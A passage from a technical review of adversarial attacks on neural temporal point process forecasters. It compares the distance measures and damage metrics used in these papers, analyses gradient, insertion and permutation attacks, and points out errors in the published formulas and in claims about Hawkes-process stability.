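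Sorting hides movement when several events move at once. If the second and third events exchange times, each moves by 2, but the sorted list of times stays the same. The time part of the distance is therefore 0, and only the two mark penalties remain. Relabelling both events without moving them would give the same distance.

The value of $\rho_c$ therefore matters a great deal. Converting the timestamps from hours to minutes multiplies the time part of the distance by 60 and leaves the mark part unchanged, so a value of $\rho_c$ that suits one dataset may be useless for another. The distance is also a sum over events, so a total of 5 is about 0.12 per event on the Twitter data, where sequences average 41 events, and 0.01 on the health data, where they average 500.

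#### What the alignment costs

Chakraborty and colleagues measure from the first event because most datasets don't record when monitoring began, and an arbitrary starting time would affect the distance. But this choice has two side effects.

First, this distance overstates how far the first event moves. Moving that event from 1 to 0.5 changes the other three events' times relative to it by 0.5 each, so the distance is 1.5, three times the actual move. In a Taobao sequence of average length (51 events), the distance is 50 times the actual move. In the Hawkes example, the first event had the least influence on the forecast.

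Second, the distance is 0 for a uniform shift, even when the shift does harm. Moving all three events in the Hawkes example 0.4 later raises the intensity at time 3 by 40%, nearly twice as much as when only the newest event is late. A shift is harmless only if the forecast target moves with the history. In the attack's loss function it does not, because the altered history is still used to predict the true event at its true time.

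#### The distance the attack optimises

The attack does not use the distance above. In the formula it minimises, the alignment is gone and a probability takes the place of the mark comparison:

$$\sum_i \Big[\, |t'_i - t_i| + \rho_c\,(1 - p_i) \,\Big] ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the attacker's model gives to the true mark $c_i$ after reading the altered sequence. Shifting all four events by 5 now costs 20 in time instead of nothing, so the free shift is no longer available. Moving the first event by 0.5 costs 0.5.

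The second substitution has a practical motive, since a mismatch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no gradient and a probability does. But the result is no longer a distance between two sequences, because it depends on the model's weights and isn't zero for an unaltered sequence. If the model gives each of four correct marks a probability of 0.4, the "distance" from the true sequence to itself is $2.4\rho_c$.

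The new term also works against the attack, because the attacker wants the true marks to become improbable and this penalty falls as $p_i$ rises. If both terms refer to the same forecast, as the notation suggests, the weights determine which effect is stronger. The attack lowers $\log p_i$, whose slope is $1/p_i$ and therefore at least 1. The slope of the penalty is $\rho_D\rho_c$, where $\rho_D$ is the weight on the whole distance. The penalty can outweigh the attack only where $p_i$ is above $1/(\rho_D\rho_c)$, which never happens if $\rho_D\rho_c$ is 1 or less.

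Chakraborty and colleagues write both formulas as $\text{Dist}$, so their statement that the attacks they compare stay within 10% of each other in distance could refer to either one. Under the first formula, two attacks could have the same distance even if one of them also shifted the entire history.

### Edit distance

Both formulas in the 2025 paper compare sequences of equal length, so neither can account for an added or removed event. Traders and bank clients mostly add events, so their changes require a different measure. An edit distance is the smallest total penalty for turning one sequence into the other by moving, inserting and deleting events. Mei and colleagues built one to score guesses about missing events. In their version, only events with the same mark can match. The penalty for moving an event is the time it moves, and each insertion or deletion has a fixed penalty $C$. Deleting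 an event and inserting it at another time has a total penalty of $2C$, so a displaced event never adds more than $2C$ to the distance.

Neuroscientists use nearly the same measure to compare the firing times of neurons. *Distinct neuronal types contribute to hybrid temporal encoding strategies* describes the Victor–Purpura distance, in which inserting or deleting a spike contributes 1 to the distance and moving it contributes $q$ per unit of time. With $q = 0$, only the number of spikes matters. With a very large $q$, two trains are far apart unless they are almost identical. *Topological features of spike trains in recurrent spiking neural networks* interprets $1/q$ as the precision of a neuron that detects coincidences. For event sequences with one mark, $1/q$ plays the role of $C$, and it has to come from knowledge of the data, since a second is a long time on a financial exchange but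 negligible in a hospital record.

The table compares the measures on the four-event example, with $C = 5$.

| Change to a, b, a, c at 1, 2, 4, 7 | Chakraborty and colleagues, as defined | Xiao and colleagues, times only | Edit distance of Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events 5 later | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Second event 1.9 later | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Second event 2.5 later | $2.5 + 2\rho_c$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
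| First event 0.5 earlier | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second and third exchange times | $2\rho_c$ | 0 | 4 |
| Second event relabelled as a | $\rho_c$ | 0 | 10 |
| New event a at 6.5 | not defined | $T - 6.5$ | 5 |

The edit distance doesn't jump when two events swap order, because each event keeps its mark as it moves. Whether that is an advantage depends on the model. In a recurrent network, a swap can abruptly change the summary of the history, even if the two events were only a second apart. The mark penalty at least accounts for such swaps, but crudely, because it is the same whether the events were a second or a week apart.

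None of these totals limits the number of edits. An attack with a time budget of 2.5 could move one event or a hundred, which matters to someone who has to falsify each entry separately. *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach for ordinary time series. Its attack alters past observations in only a few related series, and it treats sparse changes as imperceptible. *Edit-Based Flow Matching for Temporal Point Processes* (2025) describes a model that generates event sequences by inserting, deleting and substituting events. Each edit changes one event, and a substitution can move it only up to a maximum distance. An attack could similarly limit both how far each event moves and how many events change.

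### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure of damage is the log-likelihood of the true next event given the altered history. It differs from the log-likelihood of the altered history itself, which sometimes rose under attack in the Hawkes example. Chakraborty and colleagues' attacks lower the log-likelihood of the true next event, summed over the times and marks of all events. Khorshidi and colleagues report the negative of this log-likelihood, averaged over events, so a higher number means more damage in their results.

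The time error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and true event times,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |t_i - \hat t_i| ,$$

where $\hat t_i$ is usually the mean of the predicted density. (The 2025 paper prints this mean as the integral of $t$ times the intensity, without the chance of having waited that long. For a constant rate that integral is infinite, so this is probably a slip.) Mark accuracy is the share of next marks predicted correctly. A successful attack raises the time error or lowers the mark accuracy.

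Khorshidi and colleagues also use the fooling error, the average absolute difference between forecasts from the altered and unaltered histories. It does not take the true outcome into account. If the true time is 2 and an attack moves the forecast from 3 to 2, the fooling error is 1 even though the forecast is now exactly right.

Their fourth measure does compare both forecasts with the truth. With $e_k$ as the error before the attack and $e'_k$ as the error after it, the score is

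$$\frac{2}{K_+}\sum_k \frac{e'_k - e_k}{e'_k + e_k} ,$$

but the sum includes only the $K_+$ forecasts that got worse. An attack that raised one error from 1 to 3 and improved 99 other forecasts would score 1 out of a possible 2. This score cannot reveal an attack that helps the model on average.

#### Lower likelihood without a larger time error

An attack can make mark predictions worse while making time predictions better. On Taobao, Chakraborty and colleagues used a standard gradient attack with access to the model as a comparison. It reduced mark accuracy from 43.7% to 18.4%, but also reduced the time error from 0.973 to 0.708.

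The log-likelihood is the sum of time and mark terms, so an attack can lower the total by worsening only the mark forecast. If the probability of the correct mark falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the mark term drops by 1.61, whatever happens to the time forecast. An attack can also worsen the mark forecast without changing mark accuracy. With two possible marks, a drop from 0.9 to 0.51 in the correct mark's probability leaves the prediction correct but lowers the log-likelihood by 0.57.

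The log-likelihood of the true wait can also fall without the time forecast becoming less accurate. Suppose the true wait is 1 and the model predicts a constant rate $\lambda$. Its expected wait is then $1/\lambda$, and the log-likelihood of a wait $x$ is $\log\lambda - \lambda x$.

| Expected wait | Rate | Time error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −1.19 |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.8 | −1.14 |
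| 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.8 | −3.39 |

When the actual wait is 1.0, an attack that changes the expected wait from 1.8 to 0.2 leaves the time error at 0.8 but lowers the log-likelihood by 2.25. If the expected wait starts at 2.0, changing it to 0.2 reduces the time error. The absolute error treats early and late forecasts alike, but the likelihood heavily penalises a predicted rate of five events per unit of time when no event occurs for a whole unit.

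This example supports Khorshidi and colleagues' view that the mean absolute error is the least expressive of their measures. The time error is still relevant to somebody who schedules staff by the expected time of the next event, since they are no worse off in the last row than in the second. But anyone relying on the probability of an event in the next tenth of a unit is much worse off, because that probability has risen from about 5% to 39%. Chakraborty and colleagues optimise the likelihood but report only time error and mark accuracy, so their results leave out this damage to the predicted probabilities.

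### Whether anyone would notice

Chakraborty and colleagues write that the distance has to be small enough for the change to be "undetectable", but their experiments measure damage to forecasts and don't test whether a person could pick out the altered sequences. For images, a limit on pixel changes is an imperfect proxy for which changes people would notice. People aren't good at judging a list of 500 timestamps by sight, and an auditor is more likely to check it against rules and other records.

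Whether such checks catch a change is only loosely related to the distance. In the taxi data, moving a drop-off a few seconds past the next pick-up could make a trip begin before the previous one ended. The time part of the distance would be tiny, but a one-line check would find the error. In data with times on a regular grid, like the retweets mentioned earlier, a timestamp between grid points stands out however little it moved.

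Large changes can be easy to miss. If every event in a record is shifted by exactly one hour, the record passes every check on order and spacing, and it looks as if nobody adjusted the clock for summer time. Comparing it with a second record of the same events, such as a broker's copy of an exchange's messages, would immediately reveal the shift. In the intensive-care data, swapping two events in the same minute incurs two mark penalties, but an auditor could not detect the swap because the order within each minute is already random.

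Similarity also depends on what the auditor looks at. In two examples that Khorshidi and colleagues plot, the altered sequences are close to the real ones in time but not in intensity, so an auditor might miss the change when comparing timestamps but see it in a plot of the intensity. Spike-train research has the same difficulty, as Lyttle and Fellous (2011) note that there is no universal definition of "nearly identical" trains and that most analyses have to assume which features and time scales matter. *Detecting anomalous event sequences with temporal point processes* proposes scoring a whole sequence by how unusual it is, but that score doesn't measure the sequence's distance from the true record, which the auditor may not have.

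The size of a change may hardly matter to an employee editing a hospital record, because an access log lists the edit whether it shifted the recorded time of a diagnosis by a minute or by a month.

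## Attacks that move or insert event times

Khorshidi and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as the first to attack neural point processes. It presents eight attacks. Five change every gap between past events, one changes two gaps, and two insert a false event. The target networks predict only when the next event will happen, so none of the attacks changes marks. Chakraborty and colleagues addressed marked sequences in 2025.

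### The target networks and the data

Both targets are recurrent networks that condense the gaps between events into a summary $h$. The hazard is the conditional intensity written as a function of the time since the last event. The exponential-hazard model uses the same formula for the hazard as the Recurrent Marked Temporal Point Process, the exponential of a weighted sum of $h$ and the elapsed time. Training fixes the weights, so an attacker who alters past gaps can change only the term that depends on $h$. Changing that term multiplies the whole intensity curve by one factor without changing its shape.

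The other target is the fully neural model of Omi, Ueda and Aihara, in which a second network turns $h$ and the elapsed time into the cumulative intensity. An altered history can change the shape of this curve as well as its height. Khorshidi and colleagues did not attack an attention-based model, although the Transformer Hawkes Process had been published two years earlier.

They simulated 100,000 event times from each of three processes and split each set into training and test data. The Hawkes process has the intensity

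$$\lambda^*(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\beta\, e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}, \qquad \mu = 0.2,\ \alpha = 0.8,\ \beta = 1,$$

which is the process in the earlier worked example. The self-correcting process has intensity $\exp(t - N)$, where $N$ is the number of events so far. The third is a Poisson process whose rate, $0.99\sin(2\pi t/20000) + 1$, rises and falls slowly. The only real data are crime reports from Chicago, which the paper includes to test how the networks cope with the abrupt changes of the Covid-19 pandemic.

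### Changing every gap

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for classifiers, needs only one gradient calculation. Let $X$ be the list of gaps, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the training loss, here the negative log-likelihood of the next event time. The altered gaps are

$$X_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\big(X + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_X J(\theta, X)),\ \min X,\ \max X\big) .$$

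The gradient has one entry per gap, and the entry's sign is $+1$ if lengthening that gap raises the loss and $-1$ if shortening it does. The attack therefore changes every gap by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The clip function then limits each gap to the range between the shortest and longest gaps in the input, so no gap becomes negative.

The attack uses the gradient's sign, not its size, because the limit applies to each gap separately. If gap $i$ changes by $\delta_i$ and the loss has slope $g_i$ there, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. When no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, that sum is largest at $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$, where it equals $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Many tiny changes can together raise the loss a lot, so a long history gives the attacker more gaps to change.

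Because the slopes change as the gaps move, the iterative version (iFGSM) takes $k$ small steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$X^{(s+1)} = \text{clip}\big(X^{(s)} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_X J(\theta, X^{(s)})),\ X - \epsilon,\ X + \epsilon\big), \qquad X^{(0)} = X .$$

Khorshidi and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$, $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$. (Their printed formula limits each new value to within $\epsilon$ of itself, which has no effect, so they presumably meant within $\epsilon$ of the original value, as above.) Ten steps of 0.01 move a value to the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, in which case the iterative attack moves that value to the same point as FGSM, apart from the clipping.

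The iterative formula can also make gaps negative. For example, a gap of 0.05 can become $-0.05$, which places an event before its predecessor. This can happen often, since roughly a quarter of the gaps in the simulated Hawkes process are shorter than 0.1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update from a random starting point:

$$X^{(0)} = X + \text{clip}\big(Z,\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big), \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) .$$

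The random start is meant to keep the attack from getting stuck near the original input. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes the standard method as also restarting from several random points, but Khorshidi and colleagues' formula does not include these restarts.

With a limit of 0.1, starting PGD from standard normal noise probably weakens the attack. A standard normal draw falls within 0.1 of zero only 8% of the time, so clipping puts 92% of the gaps at an edge of the allowed range. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a gap by at most 0.1, so a gap that starts at the wrong edge only gets back to its true value, while one that starts at the right edge stays there. If the gradient signs stay constant, PGD moves the average gap only about half as far as iFGSM does.

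Two more variants change the step. The momentum method (miFGSM) keeps a running total of past gradients,

$$g_{s+1} = \mu_g\, g_s + \frac{\nabla_X J(\theta, X^{(s)})}{\|\nabla_X J(\theta, X^{(s)})\|_1},$$

and follows the sign of $g_{s+1}$, where $\mu_g$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. This steadies the direction and helps the attack pass over small local peaks in the loss. R+FGSM makes a small random change first and spends the rest of the limit on one FGSM step, which makes it a cheap relative of PGD. Its inventors designed it for networks that had already undergone adversarial training.

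### Changing two gaps or inserting an event

The saliency attack changes only two entries of the input. It finds the entry $i$ where the gradient is largest and the entry $j$ where it is smallest, then sets

$$X_i \leftarrow X_i + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad X_j \leftarrow X_j - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_j) .$$

The minus sign looks like a mistake. Moving $X_j$ against the sign of its own slope lowers the loss by about $\epsilon|g_j|$. As printed, the second change therefore partly undoes the first, and outweighs it when $|g_j|$ is larger than $|g_i|$.

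The two remaining attacks insert a false event between the first and last events of the sequence and drop the oldest event to keep the length fixed. If a model reads only a fixed number of recent events, any new event pushes the oldest out anyway, so dropping it gives the attacker no extra power.

In the version that Khorshidi and colleagues call gradient descent, the event starts at a random time, then moves repeatedly by a small multiple of the gradient. In their pseudocode, $\epsilon$ appears only in a stopping condition whose result the loop never changes, so it does not limit how far the event moves. The other version, time manipulation, leaves the event at its random time and needs no gradients, queries or substitute network. The paper motivates it with the example of a person who files a false crime report to mislead a police forecast. Such a person could well choose the date of the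 invented crime.

In the Hawkes example, the events are at 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, and the attacker wants to raise the intensity at time 3. The input consists of the two gaps between events, 1.0 and 0.5, and the interval from the last event to time 3 stays fixed at 0.5. Shortening either gap moves earlier events closer to time 3, which raises the intensity.

| Attack | Altered history | Change in intensity at time 3 |
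|---|---|---|
| Iterative, both gaps 0.1 shorter | 1.2, 2.1, 2.5 | +5% |
| Saliency, as printed | 1.0, 1.9, 2.5 | −3% |
| Insertion at a random time | 2.0, 2.5 and one event between 1.0 and 2.5 | +13% on average |
| Insertion at the most harmful time | 2.0, 2.5, 2.5 | +35% |

The saliency attack shifts the event times in the wrong direction here, because the second gap has the steeper slope and the printed rule lengthens it. Random insertion has more than twice the effect of the gradient attack, even though it uses no knowledge of the process. This comparison is unfair, though, because a limit of 0.1 constrains the gradient attack but not the insertion.

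### What a limit of 0.1 allows

All three simulated processes average about one event per unit of time, so 0.1 is about a tenth of the average gap between events, but its effect depends heavily on the process.

The Poisson process has no memory, but a network given only the gaps between events has to infer the current rate from them, so an attacker can mislead it by changing the gaps. At the peak, the rate is 1.99 and the average gap is about 0.5, so lengthening every gap by 0.1 makes the rate look 17% lower. At the trough, the average gap is 100, and the same change is too small for the network to detect or for the attacker to benefit from.

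The self-correcting process looked immune earlier because moving an event within the past leaves $t - N$ unchanged. Attacks that change the gaps between events can change $t - N$. If ten gaps each grow by 0.1, the history seems to last one unit of time longer with the same number of events, so $t - N$ rises by 1 and the true formula gives an intensity 2.7 times as high. A network that has learned the process well should respond similarly.

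Nobody would know in advance which of these situations applied to a real dataset. A limit stated as a fraction of the typical gap between events would at least work whether those gaps last seconds or days.

### Damage to the forecasts

Khorshidi and colleagues found that iFGSM was the most effective white-box attack overall on both networks. It raised the negative log-likelihood of the exponential-hazard model, but was less effective against it than against the fully neural model. This may be because the exponential model's hazard curve has a fixed shape, which an altered history can only scale up or down.

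The paper also calls PGD a "universal" attack among those that follow the whole gradient, which fits poorly with the success of iFGSM. The label may only reflect how similar these attacks are, since they all change the same gaps between events in mostly the same directions.

The damage at this limit seems to have been modest. Khorshidi and colleagues write that a large effect requires a larger $\epsilon$. The changes at $\epsilon = 0.1$ were statistically significant, but with thousands of test events, even a very small change can be significant.

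The time error was the least informative of the four measures, partly because the attacks follow the gradient of the likelihood, and nothing in their update rules directs them towards a larger time error.

#### Knowing the answer in advance

The loss in these attacks compares the forecast with the true time of the next event. An attacker who follows its gradient must therefore already know that time, which is what the victim is trying to predict. Goldblum and colleagues called their own trading attack unrealistic partly for this reason.

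A short calculation gives an idea of how much this knowledge is worth. Suppose an attack can multiply the exponential model's intensity by a factor $c$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative intensity up to the true event, the loss changes by

$$-\log c + (c - 1)\,\Phi .$$

Under a correct model, $\Phi$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. An attacker who always raises the intensity by 10% then increases the average loss by only 0.005 nats. An attacker who knows the outcome can raise the intensity by 10% before a late event and divide it by 1.1 before an early one, which increases the average loss by 0.075 nats, about sixteen times as much.

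Most of the harm in this simple case depends on the attacker knowing the outcome. An employee who rewrites a stored record after the fact may know it, but someone who feeds false events into a live forecast does not, and would do better to push the forecast in a fixed direction, such as always making the next event look imminent. Random insertion is the only one of the eight attacks that doesn't use the outcome.

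### Transfer between networks of different size

To test whether the attacks transfer, Khorshidi and colleagues trained larger networks of the same kind as each target, computed the attacks on them, and fed the altered sequences to the original target. They made the exponential model larger by adding recurrent units. For the fully neural model, they also tried adding layers, or units per layer, to the part that outputs the cumulative intensity.

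Stronger attacks transferred less well, and single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. A plausible explanation is that ten steps on one network fit the perturbation to the peculiarities of that network's loss, while a single step depends on broad tendencies that two networks are more likely to share. The momentum method is designed to produce perturbations that transfer, but its perturbations transferred no better than those of the simpler attacks and required more computation.

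Transferred attacks remained effective against the fully neural model, but a single-step attack on the exponential model worked only when the attacker computed it on that model itself, so the advantage of single-step attacks is of little use there.

This is an easy version of the black-box problem because the attacker already knows what kind of network the victim uses. The paper doesn't test whether a perturbation computed on the fully neural model also works against the exponential one, or the reverse. In the bank experiments of Fursov and colleagues, using a different type of network from the victim's clearly hurt the attacker on only two of four datasets. But those networks classified whole sequences, so the result may not apply to networks that forecast event times.

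### Whether attacks make a Hawkes process unstable

The branching ratio $n$ is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. Those events trigger others, so one spontaneous event leads to a family of $1 + n + n^2 + \dots$ events on average. If $n$ is below 1, the process is sub-critical and settles at a long-run rate of $\mu/(1-n)$. The average family size is then $1/(1-n)$, which is 5 when $n$ is 0.8 and 100 when $n$ is 0.99. If $n$ is above 1, the process is super-critical and the number of events grows without limit.

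Khorshidi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, followed the same project and also covers defences. Its abstract makes the strong claim that attacks "successfully transform" a Hawkes process from sub-critical to super-critical. Readers can check this claim against the table of Hawkes parameters in the 2022 paper after correcting the paper's formula for the branching ratio.

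The paper gives the ratio as $\alpha/\beta$. Each event adds $\alpha\beta e^{-\beta s}$ to the intensity after a time $s$, so the expected number of events it triggers is

$$n = \int_0^\infty \alpha\beta\, e^{-\beta s}\,ds = \alpha .$$

The ratio would be $\alpha/\beta$ if the kernel were $\alpha e^{-\beta s}$, which is also a common form. Both formulas give 0.8 in the simulation because $\beta$ equals 1, but they give different ratios for the fitted parameters, where $\beta$ differs from 1.

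The next table gives both quantities for the events fed to the networks. Where an attack depended on the target, the fitted $\beta$ differs between the two.

| Events | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/\beta$, fully neural target | $\alpha/\beta$, exponential target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test set | 0.874 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| First-order gradient attacks | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Insertion guided by the gradient | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
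| Insertion at random | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

No attack clearly pushes the correct ratio, $\alpha$, above 1. The gradient attacks bring it to 1.00 after rounding, so the exact values may be slightly above or below 1, and both insertion attacks leave it just below 1. The paper's own ratio exceeds 1 only for the guided insertion against the fully neural network. By that ratio, the gradient attacks would make the process more stable, lowering the ratio from 0.96 to 0.77.

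Khorshidi and colleagues also give parameters for the networks' forecasts.

| Attack | Fully neural: $\alpha$ | $\alpha/\beta$ | Exponential: $\alpha$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 1.04 | 0.870 | 0.92 |
| FGSM | 0.883 | 1.13 | 0.871 | 0.94 |
| iFGSM | 0.884 | 1.14 | 0.871 | 0.95 |
| miFGSM | 0.884 | 1.13 | 0.871 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.882 | 1.11 | 0.871 | 0.95 |
| R+FGSM | 0.883 | 1.13 | 0.872 | 0.96 |
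| Saliency | 0.881 | 1.08 | 0.870 | 0.93 |
| Insertion guided by the gradient | 0.888 | 1.20 | 0.881 | 1.07 |
| Insertion at random | 0.730 | 0.14 | 0.841 | 0.84 |

With $\alpha$ as the ratio, every forecast stays sub-critical. With $\alpha/\beta$, the fully neural network's forecasts are above 1 without any attack and remain so under seven of the eight attacks. Two attacks would count as a change of regime. The guided insertion raises the exponential model's forecasts from 0.92 to 1.07, which makes them super-critical, and the random insertion lowers the fully neural network's forecasts from 1.04 to 0.14, which makes them sub-critical.

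On the fully neural network, PGD shifted the parameters less than the other four attacks that change every gap, as expected if its random start wastes half of the movement. The saliency attack shifted them even less. Random insertion shifted them most, and in the opposite direction. It lowered $\alpha$ to 0.730 and raised $\beta$ from 0.843 to 5.35, so in these forecasts each event triggers fewer others and its influence fades about six times faster.

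#### Checking the fitted parameters against the event rate

The table shows that the right formula is $n = \alpha$ rather than $n = \alpha/\beta$. A Hawkes process fitted by maximum likelihood must reproduce the number of events in the data, apart from small edge effects, so $\mu/(1-n)$ should be close to the simulated rate of one event per unit of time. With $n = \alpha$, the test set and all 18 sets of forecasts give a rate of about 0.10. This is too low by the same factor of ten in every case, which suggests a misplaced decimal point in the heading of the base-rate column. Correcting it gives rates between 0.97 and 1.03. With $n = \alpha/\beta$, the corrected test set has a rate of 3.2, and the unattacked forecasts of the fully neural network have no finite rate.

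The altered events fail the same check, which is the main reason to doubt the thesis's claim. Their base rate and $\alpha$ are both almost 1 in the table as printed. For the guided insertion, these values imply about 100 events per unit of time, although the attack replaces only one event in each sequence. For the gradient attacks, they imply an unlimited number, although no gap changed by more than 0.1 and the data must still average about one event per unit.

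The fit probably failed. Two parameters both stop just short of 1, which suggests that the fitting routine reached an upper bound, and negative gaps may also have caused problems. The paper notes that a parametric model would fail to describe the altered sequences, while both neural networks kept their predicted intensities in the normal range. An analyst who fits an ordinary Hawkes model to falsified records could therefore get meaningless parameters, but this is poisoning of the data used for fitting rather than an attack on a trained network's forecasts.

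## An attack that reorders events and their marks

The 2022 attacks by Khorshidi and colleagues change when past events happened, but the networks they target do not take marks as input. In a marked sequence, an attacker can also change which type of event came first. For example, a shop's model may have learned that customers who view a tent often view a sleeping bag next, and swapping the two would mislead it. Chakraborty and colleagues published such an attack, PermTPP, in April 2025. It moves events to new positions and gives them new timestamps. It keeps each event's mark and does not add or remove events, so the number of events of each type stays the same.

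### Why gradients miss the effect of a swap

An ordinary gradient attack adds noise to each timestamp and then sorts the events, because the model reads them in time order. Sorting causes a problem because the gradient describes only the effect of very small moves. In the earlier sequence, the marks a, b, a and c occur at times 1, 2, 4 and 7. If the attacker delays the second event by less than 2, the order stays the same, but a delay of slightly more than 2 changes the marks to a, a, b, c. While the event is at time 2, the gradient contains no information about how this new order would affect the forecast, and at time 4, where the order changes, the gradient does not exist.

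Chakraborty and colleagues point out that swapping two events abruptly changes the model's summary of the history, because a different event now occupies each position. In a recurrent network, this change carries into every later summary, because each is computed from the one before. The model they attacked, the *Transformer Hawkes Process*, instead takes a weighted sum over all past events. If two events close together trade places, the first layer's sum for a later event contains the same terms as before, at slightly different times. Deeper layers pass the change on, but an attention model may still be less sensitive to such swaps than a recurrent one.

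Trying every order is also infeasible. A Taobao sequence has 51 events on average, and 51 events have about $1.6 \times 10^{66}$ possible orders. Even if each event could only swap with a direct neighbour, and only once, about 33 billion orders would remain. *Learning Permutations with Sinkhorn Policy Gradient* (2018) lists the huge number of orders and the missing gradient as the two obstacles to learning permutations.

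An attacker could use a cruder search that tries each of the 50 neighbouring swaps, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. Each step requires 50 runs of the model but no gradients. *SurvAttack* edits medical codes in much the same way. Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare their method with a search like this.

### A new order, then new times

PermTPP chooses the order first and adjusts the times afterwards. Let $\pi_i$ be the original index of the event that goes into position $i$. Swapping the second and third events in the example gives the marks a, a, b, c and the times 1, 4, 2, 7. These times are no longer in order, so the second stage adds noise $\epsilon_i$ to each of them such that

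$$t_{\pi_i} + \epsilon_i < t_{\pi_{i+1}} + \epsilon_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i < n, \qquad t_{\pi_1} + \epsilon_1 > 0 .$$

Moving the event at 4 to 2.9 and the event at 2 to 3.1 meets these conditions. Any solution must move the two events by a total of more than 2, the gap between them, so swapping events that are close together takes little movement. In the intensive-care data mentioned earlier, where many events share a recorded minute, it would take almost none.

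Adding noise to the events and then sorting them can produce every sequence that the two stages can. The two stages improve the search, because the attack can evaluate an order directly instead of finding it by chance while moving timestamps.

### Turning an order into something with a gradient

A square matrix $P$ of zeros and ones can represent a permutation. Row $i$ has its single 1 in the column of the event that goes into position $i$, so multiplying $P$ by the list of times gives the times in their new order. A soft permutation replaces the zeros and ones with fractions, while every row and column still sums to 1, so row $i$ describes a blend of events in position $i$.

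PermTPP builds this matrix with a method from *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018). The attacker's own point process model first summarizes the history for each event as $h_i$. A small network takes every pair of summaries and returns a score $S_{ij}$ for putting event $j$ into position $i$. The method then exponentiates $S_{ij}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. Finally, it divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times.

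Here is an example with three events at times 1, 2 and 4, and $\tau = 1$:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{after one row division: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.11 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.11 & 0.84 \\ 0.09 & 0.24 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The second and third positions both have their highest score for the third event. After the row division, the columns sum to 0.98, 0.47 and 1.55, so the third event appears about one and a half times and the second only half a time. Dividing by the column sums corrects this but leaves the rows summing to 1.13, 0.83 and 1.04. Further rounds shrink both errors, and the matrix settles at

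$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.17 & 0.02 \\ 0.07 & 0.31 & 0.61 \\ 0.12 & 0.51 & 0.37 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The largest entries now put the first event first, the third event second and the second event third. This order scores $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$, compared with 6 for the original order.

#### The temperature

Mena and colleagues prove that, if the divisions continue to convergence, the matrix maximises

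$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}P_{ij} - \tau \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij} .$$

The first sum rewards high scores, and the second rewards spreading each row over several events. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the second sum stops mattering, and $P$ approaches the ordinary permutation with the highest total score. The table shows this for the example.

| Temperature | Second row of $P$ | Times after applying $P$ to 1, 2, 4 |
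|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 2.2, 2.5, 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.07, 0.31, 0.61 | 1.2, 3.2, 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 | 1.0, 3.8, 2.2 |
| Towards 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 4, 2 |

At a high temperature, all three times are close to their average and the order is lost. A very low temperature makes the order clear but the gradient almost zero. With $\tau = 0.05$, raising any one score by 0.1 changes no entry of $P$ by more than 0.0001, so training gets hardly any signal about which order does more harm. Chakraborty and colleagues mention this problem but do not report the temperature they used or how many rounds of division they ran.

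Mena and colleagues also add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores, so that repeated runs can sample different orders. The formulas for PermTPP contain no such noise, although its permutation network is called "Gumbel-Sinkhorn", so the attack as written always produces the same order for the same sequence.

Long sequences need large matrices. Sequences in the Health data average 500 events, and a sequence of that length needs a matrix of 250,000 entries. The longest lists in Mena and colleagues' number-sorting test had 120 numbers, and their network made at least one mistake in 1% of those lists.

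#### Blended events

A soft permutation blends marks as well as times. If a model codes three marks as 1, 2 and 3, an equal blend of the first and third is 2, the code for an unrelated type. If the model instead uses a separate indicator for each mark, the blend is half of one type and half of another, which no real record could contain.

Blending events is harmless while the attacker trains the network, but the victim should receive real events. Mena and colleagues suggest switching to the ordinary permutation with the highest total score after training. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention doing this before feeding the test sequences to the victim's model. If the test sequences still contained blended events, some of the damage below would come from inputs that no attacker could enter in a record.

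### The noise network and the loss

A second network chooses the noise. It turns each reordered event into a vector $z_i$, a learned combination of its mark and time plus an encoding of the time. An attention layer then computes

$$s_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V z_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((Qz_i)^{\top}(Kz_j)/\sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp\left((Qz_i)^{\top}(Kz_{j'})/\sqrt{D}\right)},$$

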